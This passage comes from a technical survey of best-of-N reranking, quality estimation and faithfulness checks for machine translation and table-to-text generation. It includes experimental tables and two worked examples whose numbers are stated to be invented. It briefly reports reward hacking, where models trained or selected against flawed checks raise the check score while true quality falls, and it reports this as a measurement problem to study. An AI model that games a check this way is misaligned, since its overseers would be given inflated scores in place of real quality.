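| Heavy-tailed (very large errors are much more common) | Eventually returns to that of a random pick |
| Normal, but most variable for poor candidates | Can end up below that of a random pick |

A candidate can get an extremely high check score because it is good or because the score contains a large error. If the errors are normally distributed, one that large is so improbable that high quality is the better explanation. If their distribution has heavy tails, a huge error is nearly as likely for a bad candidate as for a good one, so the score no longer helps to tell them apart.

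In simulations with up to 65,536 candidates, *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) also found that quality kept rising when the errors were normal, but never rose clearly above its starting level when they followed the very heavy-tailed Lévy distribution. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) adds that with power-law errors, a measure can even become negatively correlated with the goal. In the worst case that *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) constructs, the loss grows with the square root of the number of candidates, so four times as many candidates can double it. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) finds that best-of-N avoids the most severe collapse when the tails are only moderately heavy.

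For tasks where an output is simply right or wrong, Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, describe selection as a race between the highest-scoring correct output and the highest-scoring incorrect one. If both groups have normally distributed scores and the incorrect ones vary more, the incorrect side catches up at roughly

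N = exp[(difference in average score)² / (2 × (difference in standard deviation)²)]

Suppose faithful descriptions score 1 point higher on average than unfaithful ones, with a standard deviation of 1. If the unfaithful scores have a standard deviation of 1.4, the highest of them catches up with the highest faithful score at about 23 candidates. With a standard deviation of 1.2, this takes about 268,000 candidates. So even when a check scores faithful descriptions higher on average, whether it is safe at a given number of candidates can depend on how much its scores for unfaithful ones vary.

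#### How often quality really falls

Selecting candidates with higher check scores can lower true quality, but often doesn't. Gui and colleagues tested 13 reward models on five tasks, with 32 candidates per question. In 6 of the 65 combinations of model and task, all in code generation, the top eighth of candidates by score were correct less often than the average candidate. In a small programming test by Reddy M and Karmakar, true quality under a learned check peaked near 512 candidates and had fallen to 0.10 by 2,048. Selecting by running the programs instead raised it to 0.83. In a larger version of the test, quality under the learned check levelled off instead of falling. None of these experiments involved translation or table descriptions.

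To look for the problem, a practitioner can have people rate a sample of candidates, sort them by check score, and see whether quality drops among the highest scores. A rising average score doesn't show that quality is improving, because the average rises with the number of candidates either way. The sample has to be large enough to cover the top of the score range, because with 64 candidates per source, the selected one comes from the top 1% of scores about 47% of the time.

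The simplest remedy is to limit N. Gui and colleagues used half of the data to choose the limit and the other half to test it. In the six bad combinations, the limit raised the share of correct answers by 9.2 percentage points compared with always using 32 candidates. Across all 65 combinations, the gain was only 0.9 points. Khalaf and colleagues' method, HedgeTune, also tunes N on examples with known quality.

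Soft best-of-N picks a candidate at random, favoring those with higher scores. It did about as well as the limit in the tests by Gui and colleagues. For robot control, *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) found only a modest benefit, and no single setting was best for both safety and task completion. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) lowers the scores of candidates that look unlike typical outputs. With this penalty, results kept improving as N grew, while with ordinary best-of-N they improved and then got worse.

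Yano and colleagues propose a stopping rule that needs no human ratings. It fits two normal curves to the scores and assumes that the group with the higher average is correct. That assumption fails if the check consistently gives high scores to a certain kind of bad output, which is when the rule would matter most.

Improving the check with more training data helps, but slowly. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) tested reward models trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, using up to 8,192 candidates. The best achievable gain grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the amount of training data.

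### Metric interference

Even when reranking improves translations, the improvement is hard to measure with automatic scores. If COMET chose the translations, a higher COMET score afterwards is to be expected. Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025) call this metric interference and study it in two settings in *Adding Chocolate to MINT*.

In one experiment, researchers trained a small model on 80,000 translation pairs that a quality estimation (QE) model had picked from a pool of 10 million. Each QE model tended to give higher scores to the system trained on its own picks, but by most scores, including those based on word overlap, training on picked pairs worked better than training on a random sample.

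The effect was stronger in decoding. Pombal and colleagues had Tower-v2-7B, a translation model, generate 20 candidates per source and used MBR to choose among them. These are the English–Chinese results on WMT23, where chrF measures how many short character sequences a translation shares with the reference:

| Decoding | COMET | BLEURT | XCOMET-XL | chrF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 87.22 | 72.89 | 87.27 | 43.23 |
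| MBR with COMET | 88.38 | 72.55 | 87.95 | 39.75 |
| MBR with BLEURT | 87.06 | 74.33 | 87.61 | 38.91 |
| MBR with chrF | 87.15 | 72.78 | 86.76 | 43.45 |

On COMET, BLEURT and chrF, the system that scores best is the one that used that metric to select its outputs. A gain of more than one COMET point would normally mean that people prefer the new system more than 90% of the time. But here BLEURT fell slightly and chrF fell by 3.5 points, so it is unclear how much of the COMET gain is real.

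Language-model judges have the same problem. Selecting Chinese–English translations with the judge Prometheus 2 raised their Prometheus 2 rating from 3.54 to 4.06, but lowered COMET from 81.58 to 80.78 and chrF from 49.80 to 46.99.

#### Loss of agreement with people

Human ratings confirmed the distortion. Pombal and colleagues compared differences in COMET with differences in human scores on English–Chinese data from WMT24. Large COMET gains came with lower human scores more often for translations selected by COMET than for GPT-4's translations, which had not been selected this way. The distortion also appeared in WMT24's system rankings, where Tower-v2 with COMET-based MBR ranked first in all 11 language pairs by automatic scores, but not by human judgement.

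#### Why another neural score is not enough

A common precaution is to select outputs with one score and evaluate them with another. This works only if the two scores have different errors. Most neural translation scores have similar architectures and were trained on similar human ratings, so a translation that COMET scores too high is likely to score too high on the others too. COMET and BLEURT scores for individual translations correlated at 0.75, and selecting with BLEURT distorted COMET scores in much the same way as selecting with COMET did, but less.

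Switching to another score didn't improve the rankings either. Pombal and colleagues measured how well each score reproduced the human ranking of Tower-v2 against strong competitors, with 1 being a perfect match. COMET reached 0.678 despite the interference, MetricX 0.652 and XCOMET 0.648.

Interference can also favour a baseline. Koneru and colleagues used reranking with XCOMET-XL as a baseline and evaluated with a larger version of the same metric, XCOMET-XXL. This probably inflated the scores of the reranked translations, so the advantage of their word-level check may be larger than measured.

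#### Correcting the score

Pombal and colleagues propose a correction called MINTADJUST:

1. Take translations from a system that didn't use COMET for selection, and score them with COMET and several other metrics.
2. Train a model to predict the COMET score from the other scores.
3. For the system that did use COMET, replace its COMET scores with the model's predictions.

If COMET overrates a translation and the other scores don't, the prediction will be lower than the original score. Agreement with the human ranking rose only slightly against strong competitors, from 0.678 to 0.685, and stayed at 0.828 over all competitors. One version reached 0.866 over all competitors by using only reference-based scores and training on every other system. It was the best of many combinations that Pombal and colleagues tried, so its advantage may not hold on new data.

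The warning sign of interference is that the check score and closely related scores rise while word overlap falls. This pattern is a good reason to have people compare the outputs, but it doesn't show that the outputs got worse. In the English–Japanese test by Tan and colleagues, people rated the reranked translations higher even though word overlap had stopped rising.

### Chinese text in Icelandic translations

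Tan and colleagues found a case where reranking clearly made translations worse. When they translated from English into Icelandic with Qwen2.5, all the neural scores rose steadily as the number of candidates increased to 1,024. But BLEU and chrF++, a variant of chrF, fell for every model size except the largest, which has 72 billion parameters. The chosen translations often contained long stretches of text in other languages, particularly Chinese.

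They illustrate this with a randomly selected passage about prison oversight. The score is from KIWI22, the QE model that chose the translations:

| Candidates | KIWI22 score | Chosen translation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | Garbled Icelandic |
| 16 | 0.36 | Garbled Icelandic |
| 256 | 0.41 | Garbled Icelandic with a long passage in Chinese |
| 1,024 | 0.80 | Chinese, apart from the first two letters |

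The Chinese text conveys the English passage fairly well, and much better than the garbled Icelandic does. KIWI22 receives only the source and the translation, neither of which specifies the target language. Its score may therefore be reasonable as a measure of shared meaning, but the text is useless to an Icelandic reader. The failure also resembles the calculation with rare flaws, because text almost entirely in Chinese won only when there were 1,024 candidates, and it then scored far above the rest.

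Evaluating with other neural scores didn't expose the problem, because they rose too, even though they were computed with an Icelandic reference. The drop in word overlap did expose it, and a glance at the output would have too. Tan and colleagues did not test a remedy, but an obvious one is to run a language identifier on each candidate and discard those in the wrong language before reranking, although this could miss a single foreign word. A stronger translation model also seems to help, since word overlap did not fall for the 72B model.

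### What translation scores overlook

#### Numbers and names

A wrong number changes few words but can make a translation useless. *Identifying Weaknesses in Machine Translation Metrics Through Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (2022) found that MBR with COMET chose translations with more wrong numbers and names than either beam search or MBR with word-overlap scores. In several cases, MBR selected a translation with a wrong number even though most of the candidates had the right one. MBR can select a candidate with an error that few others share if the utility score barely changes when a number does.

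This result concerns early versions of COMET, and it is unclear how far newer scores have fixed the problem. The researchers detected the problem by extracting numbers and people's names from each translation and comparing them with the source and the reference. Practitioners can make a similar comparison with the source alone to reject candidates before reranking, but it needs to allow for legitimate changes, such as "3 p.m." becoming "15:00".

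#### Length

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Penalizing Length*, tested whether QE scores change with length even when quality stays the same. They took human translations that they considered free of errors and extended each passage from one segment to five. All six scorers rated the longer passages lower, by 1.5 to 13.5 points out of 100, depending on the scorer and the language. A system that accepts only translations above a fixed score will therefore reject correct translations more often when they are long.

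Reranking compares translations of the same source, so a different test is more relevant to it. Zhang and colleagues collected 1,759 pairs of translations, one longer than the other, that two professional annotators had judged equally good. The table shows how often the shorter one had the higher score, with ties counted as half:

| Scorer | From English | Into English |
|---|---|---|
| MetricX-24 QE | 56.4% | 51.9% |
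| CometKiwi | 50.4% | 60.4% |
| XCOMET-XL | 52.4% | 53.5% |
| Qwen3-8B as judge | 49.9% | 48.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as judge | 40.6% | 42.2% |

With roughly 850 to 900 pairs in each direction, differences of about 3 points from 50% could be chance. The clearest biases are that CometKiwi tended to score shorter translations into English higher, and Gemini tended to score longer ones higher in both directions. Since the translations in each pair were equally good, the test doesn't show that these scorers reward omissions or additions. But when scores are close, a bias towards short translations could favour one that leaves something out, and a bias towards long ones could favour one with an invented detail.

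Larger versions of MetricX-24 were no less biased against long passages. Zhang and colleagues traced this bias to training data with too few long, error-free translations. Training the metric to predict errors per unit of length reduced the penalty for passages of more than three segments. Comparing the average length of the chosen translations with that of all candidates can reveal a length bias in reranking.

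#### The source itself

A score can take the source as input and still depend mainly on the reference. Gain, Appicharla and Ekbal (2026), in *Source-Free MT Evaluation Is Not MT Evaluation*, tested this with 6,902 good translations. They replaced either the source or the reference with an unrelated sentence and measured how much the score worsened:

| Scorer | Original | Wrong source | Wrong reference |
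|---|---|---|---|
| COMET (higher is better) | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.45 |
| XCOMET-XXL (higher is better) | 0.85 | 0.44 | 0.24 |
| MetricX-24 (lower is better) | 3.2 | 12.5 | 15.6 |

A wrong reference changed COMET's score 10.4 times as much as a wrong source did. The ratio was 1.5 for XCOMET-XXL and 1.34 for MetricX-24, so newer scores depend much more on the source. For translations out of English, MetricX-24 was about equally sensitive to both.

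For MBR, this suggests that using COMET as the utility does little to prevent an omission that most candidates share. Gain and colleagues recommend QE as the main way to assess whether a translation preserves meaning, but they did not test whether using QE leads to better choices in decoding. Their replacement test is easy to repeat with any scorer, but it is crude, because a score can fall when the source is unrelated and still stay the same when one detail is wrong.

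#### Gender and unfinished text

QE models also have social biases that can lead to unfaithful choices. Zaranis, Attanasio and colleagues (2024), in *Watching the Watchers*, found that QE models scored masculine forms higher than feminine ones when the source didn't reveal a person's gender. Even when the context made the gender clear, models that used it chose the wrong form more often for women than for men. Scoring pairs of translations that differ only in gender would reveal this bias.

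Ordinary QE models tend to score unfinished translations too low. *Early-Exit and Instant Confidence Translation Quality Estimation* (2025) proposes a version of COMET for such translations that can help a decoder drop unpromising candidates early.

### What support checks overlook

A support check doesn't penalise omissions, so sampling more candidates makes it more likely that an almost empty description, such as "The Mill is a restaurant", will win. If support is weighted heavily, such a description will beat a fuller one with a slightly lower support score. When this happens, the chosen descriptions mention fewer of the table's values as the number of candidates grows. Garneau and Lamontagne's decoder guards against this by penalising predicted omissions as well as additions.

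A check can also fail in the opposite way, by rewarding padding. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) examined a check that scored written explanations only on whether they cited enough support for a decision. Because it didn't penalise irrelevant citations, it gave the worse of two explanations the higher score in 20.8% of comparisons, with ties counted as half. When the researchers trained a model against this check, the check's score became nearly perfect while the true score fell behind. Training against a judge instead did about as well as training against an exact check.

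That experiment involved training rather than decoding, but reranking with such a check would favour the same padded texts. In table-to-text, the risk is greatest on datasets such as ToTTo, where a description should cover only the highlighted cells. If the check compares a sentence with the whole table, the sentence can include irrelevant cells without lowering its score. Comparing it with only the highlighted cells would penalise most of this padding, but might also reject legitimate context, such as the table's title.

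## How much checking to do, and when another remedy works better

Each additional candidate takes about the same computation to generate, but a large pool improves some sentences a lot and others almost not at all. A developer has to decide how many candidates to generate, and whether the same computation would help more if used for a larger model, further training or a second draft.

### How quickly the gains run out

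Garcia Gilabert, Sennrich and Martins (2026), in *When is more search useful?*, generated 1,024 translations for each of 960 English sentences in Spanish, Russian and German, using four small models. They then drew smaller pools at random to estimate Q(n), the average quality of the chosen translation when n candidates are available. They defined three quantities:

total gain = Q(1,024) − Q(1)

marginal gain from b more candidates = Q(n + b) − Q(n)

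saturation point = the smallest n at which Q(n) ≥ Q(1) + 0.95 × total gain

With 128 candidates, about 60% of sentences had reached their saturation point. This figure is for TowerPlus-2B, a small translation model. It doesn't follow that the other 40% still had much to gain, as these invented COMET scores show:

| Sentence | Q(1) | Q(8) | Q(128) | Q(1,024) | Total gain | Saturated at 128? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
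| A | 80.0 | 84.5 | 85.8 | 86.0 | 6.0 | Yes (needs 85.7) |
| B | 80.0 | 80.3 | 80.7 | 81.0 | 1.0 | No (needs 80.95) |

Sentence B is unsaturated, but another 896 candidates would add only 0.3 points. Under the definition, a sentence also counts as saturated at one candidate if reranking makes its translation worse, because the total gain is then negative.

The average gains are more useful for planning. Going from 8 to 256 candidates raised COMET by about 1 point out of 100 for Qwen3-8B, and by 2 to 4 points for the much weaker Qwen3-1.7B.

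#### Predicting which sentences will gain

The best early predictor of total gain was the model's uncertainty (the entropy of its next-word probabilities) as it generated a single greedy translation. This uncertainty correlated with total gain at 0.57 to 0.69 for MBR, which compares candidates with one another, and at 0.35 to 0.43 for QE reranking. It predicted the saturation point poorly, with correlations of at most 0.23. A developer can therefore guess which sentences will benefit, but not how many candidates each one needs.

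Once some candidates exist, their variety is a better guide to which sentences should get more for MBR. If eight translations mean nearly the same thing, the next eight probably will too. Garcia Gilabert and colleagues generated 8 candidates for every sentence, then extended a tenth of the sentences to 256. For English–German with Qwen3-4B, the chosen sentences gained about 5 COMET points when picked for the variety of their candidates and 2 when picked at random. They would have gained 10 if the researchers had known in advance which sentences would gain most. For QE reranking, no signal clearly beat random choice in this test.

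The MBR results are inflated because COMET both chose the translations and measured the gain. In a smaller test, the correlation between uncertainty and total gain fell from 0.49 to 0.27 when XCOMET measured the gain instead. The researchers also did not compare selective extension with dividing the same total computation evenly among all sentences.

### A stopping rule

QUIT, the early-stopping method by Chen and colleagues, watches the check score instead of trying to predict the gain. With their recommended setting it works like this:

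1. The model generates eight candidates, and the program records the best check score so far.
2. After eight such batches, the program compares the highest and lowest of the eight recorded scores.
3. If they differ by no more than 0.001, it returns the current best translation.
4. Otherwise it clears the record and starts another eight batches, up to a maximum of 512 candidates.

With generation stopped early, the whole process ran 3.4 to 4.1 times as fast for QE reranking and 1.5 to 2.7 times as fast for MBR, and most quality scores stayed statistically equivalent to those with all 512 candidates. Stopping early helps because generation takes most of the time. For MBR, generating 512 candidates took an average of 53.5 seconds per segment, while comparing them took 1.4 seconds, so methods that only speed up the comparisons made the whole process at most 5% faster.

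For QE reranking, though, when the rule stops the program depends mostly on luck. The best score rises only when a new candidate beats all earlier ones, and the best of the first 64 candidates is equally likely to be in any of the eight batches. If it is in the first batch, which happens one time in eight, the score does not change in the other seven and the program stops. The same reasoning applied to later batches gives an average of about 154 candidates for any sentence, however much that sentence could gain. With a threshold close to zero, Chen and colleagues measured an average of 144.

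Their own test of the signal supports the same conclusion. On a scale where 0 is random and 1 is perfect, the signal scored about 0.16 at identifying risky places to stop for QE reranking, and about 0.36 for MBR. A fixed limit of around 130 candidates might therefore do as well as QUIT for QE reranking, but their main results compare QUIT only with the full 512.

Stopping early sometimes improved the translations. For Hy-MT2, the strongest of the three translation models, the error penalty from a language-model judge fell from 2.37 with all 512 candidates to 2.06 with QUIT. For Qwen3-8B on the harder WMT25 texts, most scores got slightly worse.

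When a large language model compares candidates in pairs, judging can take many more calls than generating the candidates. For WMT26, Wu and colleagues generated eight translations with each of two commercial models. Comparing all 16 in pairs, in both orders, would have taken 240 calls to the judge. Instead, they ran a tournament within each model's translations and then compared only each winner with the other model's candidates, which took 142 calls. That is still about nine judging calls per translation, so reducing the number of comparisons is worthwhile here.

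### Long documents

Most reranking experiments use sentences or short paragraphs. *Quality Estimation Reranking for Document-Level Translation* (Mrozinski, Kang and colleagues, 2025) tested reranking on longer texts, translated between English and Japanese by three models. The best learned scorer, SLIDE, divides a document into blocks of seven sentences, scores each block with CometKiwi and averages the results.

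Choosing among 32 candidates with SLIDE raised BLEURT by an average of 5.09 points out of 100, while choosing between two raised it by 2.00. On the longest documents, with 512 to 1,024 tokens in the source, the gain from 32 candidates was only 2.34. With a language model scoring each translation from 0 to 100, it was 1.40.

A single score for a long text distinguishes candidates less well, partly because good and bad sentences cancel out. Suppose the quality of each sentence varies independently between candidates, with a standard deviation of 1. The average over 16 sentences has a standard deviation of 1/√16, or 0.25. Even if the scores are perfectly accurate, choosing the best of eight whole documents gains about 1.42 × 0.25 = 0.36 per sentence, while choosing the best of eight candidates for each sentence gains 1.42. All eight documents may contain serious errors in different places.

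This effect is large enough to explain the measured drop. The average text in the study had 4.3 sentences, and at the same sentence length the longest ones would have 16 to 32. Cancelling out alone would then leave roughly 37% to 52% of the average gain, and the measured share was 46%. There are other causes too:

- CometKiwi reads at most 512 tokens of source and translation together, so without SLIDE's blocks it misses the end of a long text. BLEURT has a similar limit, which makes the measured gains on long documents less reliable.
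- Translators merge and split sentences, so the third sentence of the translation may not match the third sentence of the source. Scoring sentence by sentence and averaging gained 4.23 points, compared with 5.13 for CometKiwi on the whole text.
- Language models often give several candidates the same score, which leaves the choice to chance.

One way round the problem is to translate and rerank one paragraph at a time, with the chosen translations of earlier paragraphs in the prompt to keep names and terms consistent. Mrozinski and colleagues did not test this, and they had no human judgements. Another option is the word-level check by Koneru and colleagues, which had its largest advantage on paragraphs.

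### Training the model to prefer faithful text

A check has to run on every output, whereas training changes the model once. SCOPE, the training method by Duong and colleagues, has three stages:

1. Ordinary training on half of the examples produces a first model.
2. For each table in the other half, a program writes a corrupted description. It takes most words from the first model but, with a probability of about 0.5 at each step, takes one from the original language model, which doesn't see the table.
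3. Further training teaches the first model to prefer the human description to the corrupted one.

One table lists Daniel Henry Chamberlain as the 76th governor of South Carolina, in office from December 1, 1874. The corrupted description called him a US Representative and the 7th governor, in office from December 18, 1974. Text like this is fluent and close to the subject, so the model has to use the table to tell it from the real description. Too little corruption left the two descriptions so similar that training made both less likely and the model began to repeat itself, while too much made the difference so obvious that the model learned little.

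The third stage minimises

loss = −log σ(0.1 × [log(p(good) / p₀(good)) − log(p(bad) / p₀(bad))])

Here p is the model in training, p₀ is a frozen copy of the first model, and σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss starts at 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the good description and halves that of the bad one, the loss falls to 0.63.

#### Comparison with checks during decoding

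Duong and colleagues compared SCOPE with three decoding methods, which they applied to models with ordinary training on the full dataset. These are the entailment scores for Llama 2 7B, where FeTaQA is a set of questions about tables:

| Method | ToTTo | E2E | FeTaQA | WebNLG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 46.4 | 92.6 | 39.1 | 79.4 |
| With context-aware decoding | 46.3 | 92.7 | 39.7 | 79.6 |
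| With PMI decoding | 46.4 | 92.7 | 39.2 | 79.5 |
| With critic-driven decoding | 46.2 | 92.7 | 39.1 | 79.5 |
| SCOPE | 51.9 | 94.6 | 43.0 | 83.4 |

The decoding methods barely changed the scores of the three models tested. The main exception was context-aware decoding, which raised Llama 2 13B's score on WebNLG from 80.1 to 82.6. SCOPE reached 84.4 with the same model on WebNLG, but it lowered the model's score on E2E from 93.4 to 91.6.

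GPT-4 also compared each method's outputs with those from ordinary training:

| Method | ToTTo: win / tie / loss | WebNLG: win / tie / loss |
|---|---|---|
| Context-aware decoding | 3% / 93% / 3% | 9% / 82% / 9% |
| PMI decoding | 3% / 94% / 3% | 8% / 84% / 8% |
| Critic-driven decoding | 4% / 92% / 4% | 7% / 86% / 7% |
| SCOPE | 35% / 47% / 18% | 30% / 56% / 14% |

Human annotators, who compared only SCOPE with ordinary training, also preferred SCOPE.

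#### Why the checks did so little

The weights explain the ties. Duong and colleagues tuned each method for the best entailment score, which gave the critic weights between 0.01 and 0.10 on the four table datasets. On WebNLG the weight was 0.01 for all three models, while Lango and Dušek had used 0.25. Suppose the critic gives one word a probability of 0.95 and another 0.05. This can overturn a twofold difference in the generator's probabilities at a weight of 0.25, but a difference of only 3% at 0.01.

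Tuning also gave context-aware decoding weights of only 0.01 to 0.09, compared with the usual 0.5. At 0.03, the setting for Llama 2 7B on WebNLG, a word that the table makes fifty times as likely gains only 12%. The decoders were therefore close to ordinary decoding, presumably because heavier weights lowered the entailment score during tuning.

Duong and colleagues suggest that the critic and PMI methods suited the smaller models of an older design they were built for. They also suggest that context-aware and PMI decoding suit summaries better than tables, and the results on summaries partly support this. With Llama 2 7B on PubMed, a set of medical articles, context-aware decoding with a tuned weight of 0.40 raised an automatic faithfulness score from 46.9 to 52.7, while SCOPE reached 58.2.

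Another possible reason is that the critic learns from the same human descriptions as the generator. If those descriptions contain details that are missing from the tables, the critic learns to accept the additions it should catch.

SCOPE's inventors ran this comparison of their method with the critic, which is a reason for caution. They seem to have given the critic a fair chance, since they tuned its weight separately for every model and dataset, replaced its classifier with a stronger one, and used the training recipe that worked best in the original paper. But they also tuned SCOPE on the same entailment score, and they left out DIVER and best-of-N reranking. The evidence that light word-by-word checks add little to a 7B model trained on the task is fairly good. The size of SCOPE's lead is less certain, and the study doesn't show how well the checks would work on a model that is only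 prompted.

SCOPE also has drawbacks. It lowered Llama 2 7B's BLEU score on E2E from 41.8 to 38.7. When Duong and colleagues applied it to a general-purpose version of the same model, the entailment score on ToTTo rose by only 1.9 points, compared with 5.5 for the specialised version.

### What the same computation buys elsewhere

Tan and colleagues' English–Chinese results let us compare using a larger model against generating more candidates. The computation column uses their formula with the same example lengths as before: 100 tokens for the prompt, 50 for a translation, and 100 for the source and translation together. One translation by the 72B model counts as 1.

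| Qwen2.5 model | Candidates | Computation | XCOMET | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 1 | 0.04 | 70.9 | 30.4 |
| 3B | 8 | 0.18 | 74.7 | 31.7 |
| 3B | 1,024 | 19 | 77.7 | 31.7 |
| 14B | 1 | 0.19 | 76.4 | 37.5 |
| 14B | 8 | 0.69 | 79.1 | 38.0 |
| 72B | 1 | 1 | 77.3 | 40.6 |
| 72B | 8 | 3.4 | 79.5 | 40.9 |

A single translation by the 14B model takes about as much computation as eight by the 3B model and scores higher. The 3B model needs 1,024 candidates and 19 times the computation to match one translation by the 72B model on XCOMET, and its BLEU score is still 9 points lower. Some of the XCOMET gain from reranking may also be metric interference. A sensible order is to use the largest model that fits in memory and then add a few candidates.

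#### Training

Tan and colleagues also compared reranking with MT-Zero-R1, a method that trains Qwen2.5 using a QE score as the reward. The trained 7B model scored 78.0 on XCOMET with one translation, compared with 77.0 for the untrained model with eight candidates. But the trained model's BLEU score was only 27.8, compared with 35.8 for the untrained one, so training on a QE score can go wrong in much the same way as selecting by one. A 3B version trained on a mixture of BLEU and QE scored higher on BLEU than the untrained model with eight candidates (34.3 compared with 31.7) but lower on XCOMET (72.0 compared with 74.7).

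Whether training takes less computation than generating extra candidates depends on how many texts the system will write. Training on a token takes roughly three times as much computation as reading it. In SCOPE's last stage, the model trains on two descriptions per table and the frozen copy reads both. If a table and its description have 150 tokens, each table takes about (2 × 3 + 2 × 1) × 150 = 1,200 token readings, plus 150 to create the corrupted text. For 50,000 tables, the total is 67.5 million token readings. Generating eight candidates instead of one adds 7 × 50 = 350 per output, so training takes less computation after about 190,000 outputs. Below that number, generating candidates takes less, and it needs no training data. Checks inside decoding also add computation to every output. DIVER, for example, ran at about 0.6 times normal speed.

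#### Revision

The simplest alternative is to ask the model to improve its first translation. In *Ladders in Chaos*, Wu and colleagues found that a second attempt by Qwen3-32B raised COMET by about 1.5 points for English–Russian, and annotators preferred second attempts on accuracy, fluency and style. Most of the benefit came in the first two or three rounds. After about five, scores levelled off and sometimes fell.

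If the second request adds 20 tokens of instructions, one revision takes between 70 and 220 token readings, depending on whether the program can reuse its work on the prompt. That is about as many as one to four extra candidates take. Revision can produce a good sentence that no independent sample contained, but its rounds must run one after another, so it is slower than generating candidates in parallel. One or two rounds seem to be the limit for faithfulness, since 30 rounds with selection gave less accurate translations than 30 independent attempts.

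Having the model reason longer before translating seems less useful. *Test-Time Scaling of Reasoning Models for Machine Translation* (2025) reports that quality levelled off quickly in direct translation, and that forcing models to continue past the point where they would naturally stop consistently lowered it. Longer reasoning did help models trained for a particular domain, up to a point.

### A translation service

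Suppose a company uses a 14B model to translate repair manuals from English into German. The numbers in this example are invented. Translators examine 300 segments and find errors in 60: 22 have a wrong number or part name, 20 have another mistranslation, 12 leave something out and 6 add something.

Before choosing a check, the company needs to know whether the model's candidates include correct translations. It generates eight candidates for each of the 60 faulty segments, and the translators find at least one correct candidate for 46 of them. Even a perfect check would leave errors in the other 14, mostly in technical terms that the model hasn't learned. Those segments need a glossary in the prompt or a better model.

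The company then tries four remedies on all 300 segments. Computation is relative to one translation by the 14B model:

| Remedy | Errors fixed | Good segments spoiled | Faulty segments left | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight candidates, QE | 30 | 6 | 36 | 3.5 |
| Eight candidates, number check, then QE | 37 | 5 | 28 | 3.5 |
| One translation by a 72B model | 33 | 5 | 32 | 5.1 |
| One revision | 20 | 8 | 48 | 1.5 to 2.5 |

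The number check rejects any candidate whose figures or part numbers don't match the source. It works well because it targets the largest group of errors.

The difference between 28 and 32 faulty segments is too small to matter. If the two remedies gave different results on 20 segments, 12 in favour of one and 8 in favour of the other, McNemar's statistic would be only 0.8, far from significant. The company can therefore choose eight candidates with the number check, which need less computation and about a quarter of the memory. It should test that choice on new segments, because the best of four results on one sample is likely to be partly luck. It can also draw smaller sets from the same candidates to see whether four would do nearly as well as eight.

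For a company that already uses one of the strongest commercial models, the number check would still be worth running but QE probably wouldn't, because QE scores ranked translations by such systems little better than chance. A language model that compares candidates in pairs is more reliable, and its cost may be acceptable for safety warnings if not for the whole manual.

### A table-description system

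Suppose a booking site has trained an 8B model to describe hotels from a table of facilities. The numbers are again invented. Editors check 400 descriptions and find errors in 48. Of these, 40 add a detail that isn't in the table, such as "a short walk from the beach", 5 omit a required field, and 3 give a wrong value.

A recovery check such as DIVER would be a poor choice here because it mainly prevents omissions. A support check targets additions, but the editors find that for 28 of the 40 descriptions with additions, all eight candidates contain one, so reranking could fix at most the other 12.

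The cause is in the training data. In a sample of 200 human-written descriptions, 70 mention something that isn't in the table, because the writers had also seen photographs. The model has learned to add similar details, though it has no photographs to take them from. A critic trained on these descriptions would treat the additions as correct. SCOPE could reinforce them, because it trains the model to prefer the human description.

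The site should therefore correct or remove those descriptions and train the model again. If the model still adds details, SCOPE is a reasonable next step, and the site writes enough descriptions to make it worthwhile. The site can then check that the source supports the finished text and that every required field appears, so that a nearly empty description doesn't pass.

If the site instead prompts a commercial model that it can't retrain, it can tell the model to use only the table, then generate a few candidates and run the same two checks on them. If no candidate passes, the site can use a template that inserts the name, location and facilities into fixed sentences. The result is duller to read, but it can't add details that aren't in the table, such as a nearby beach.
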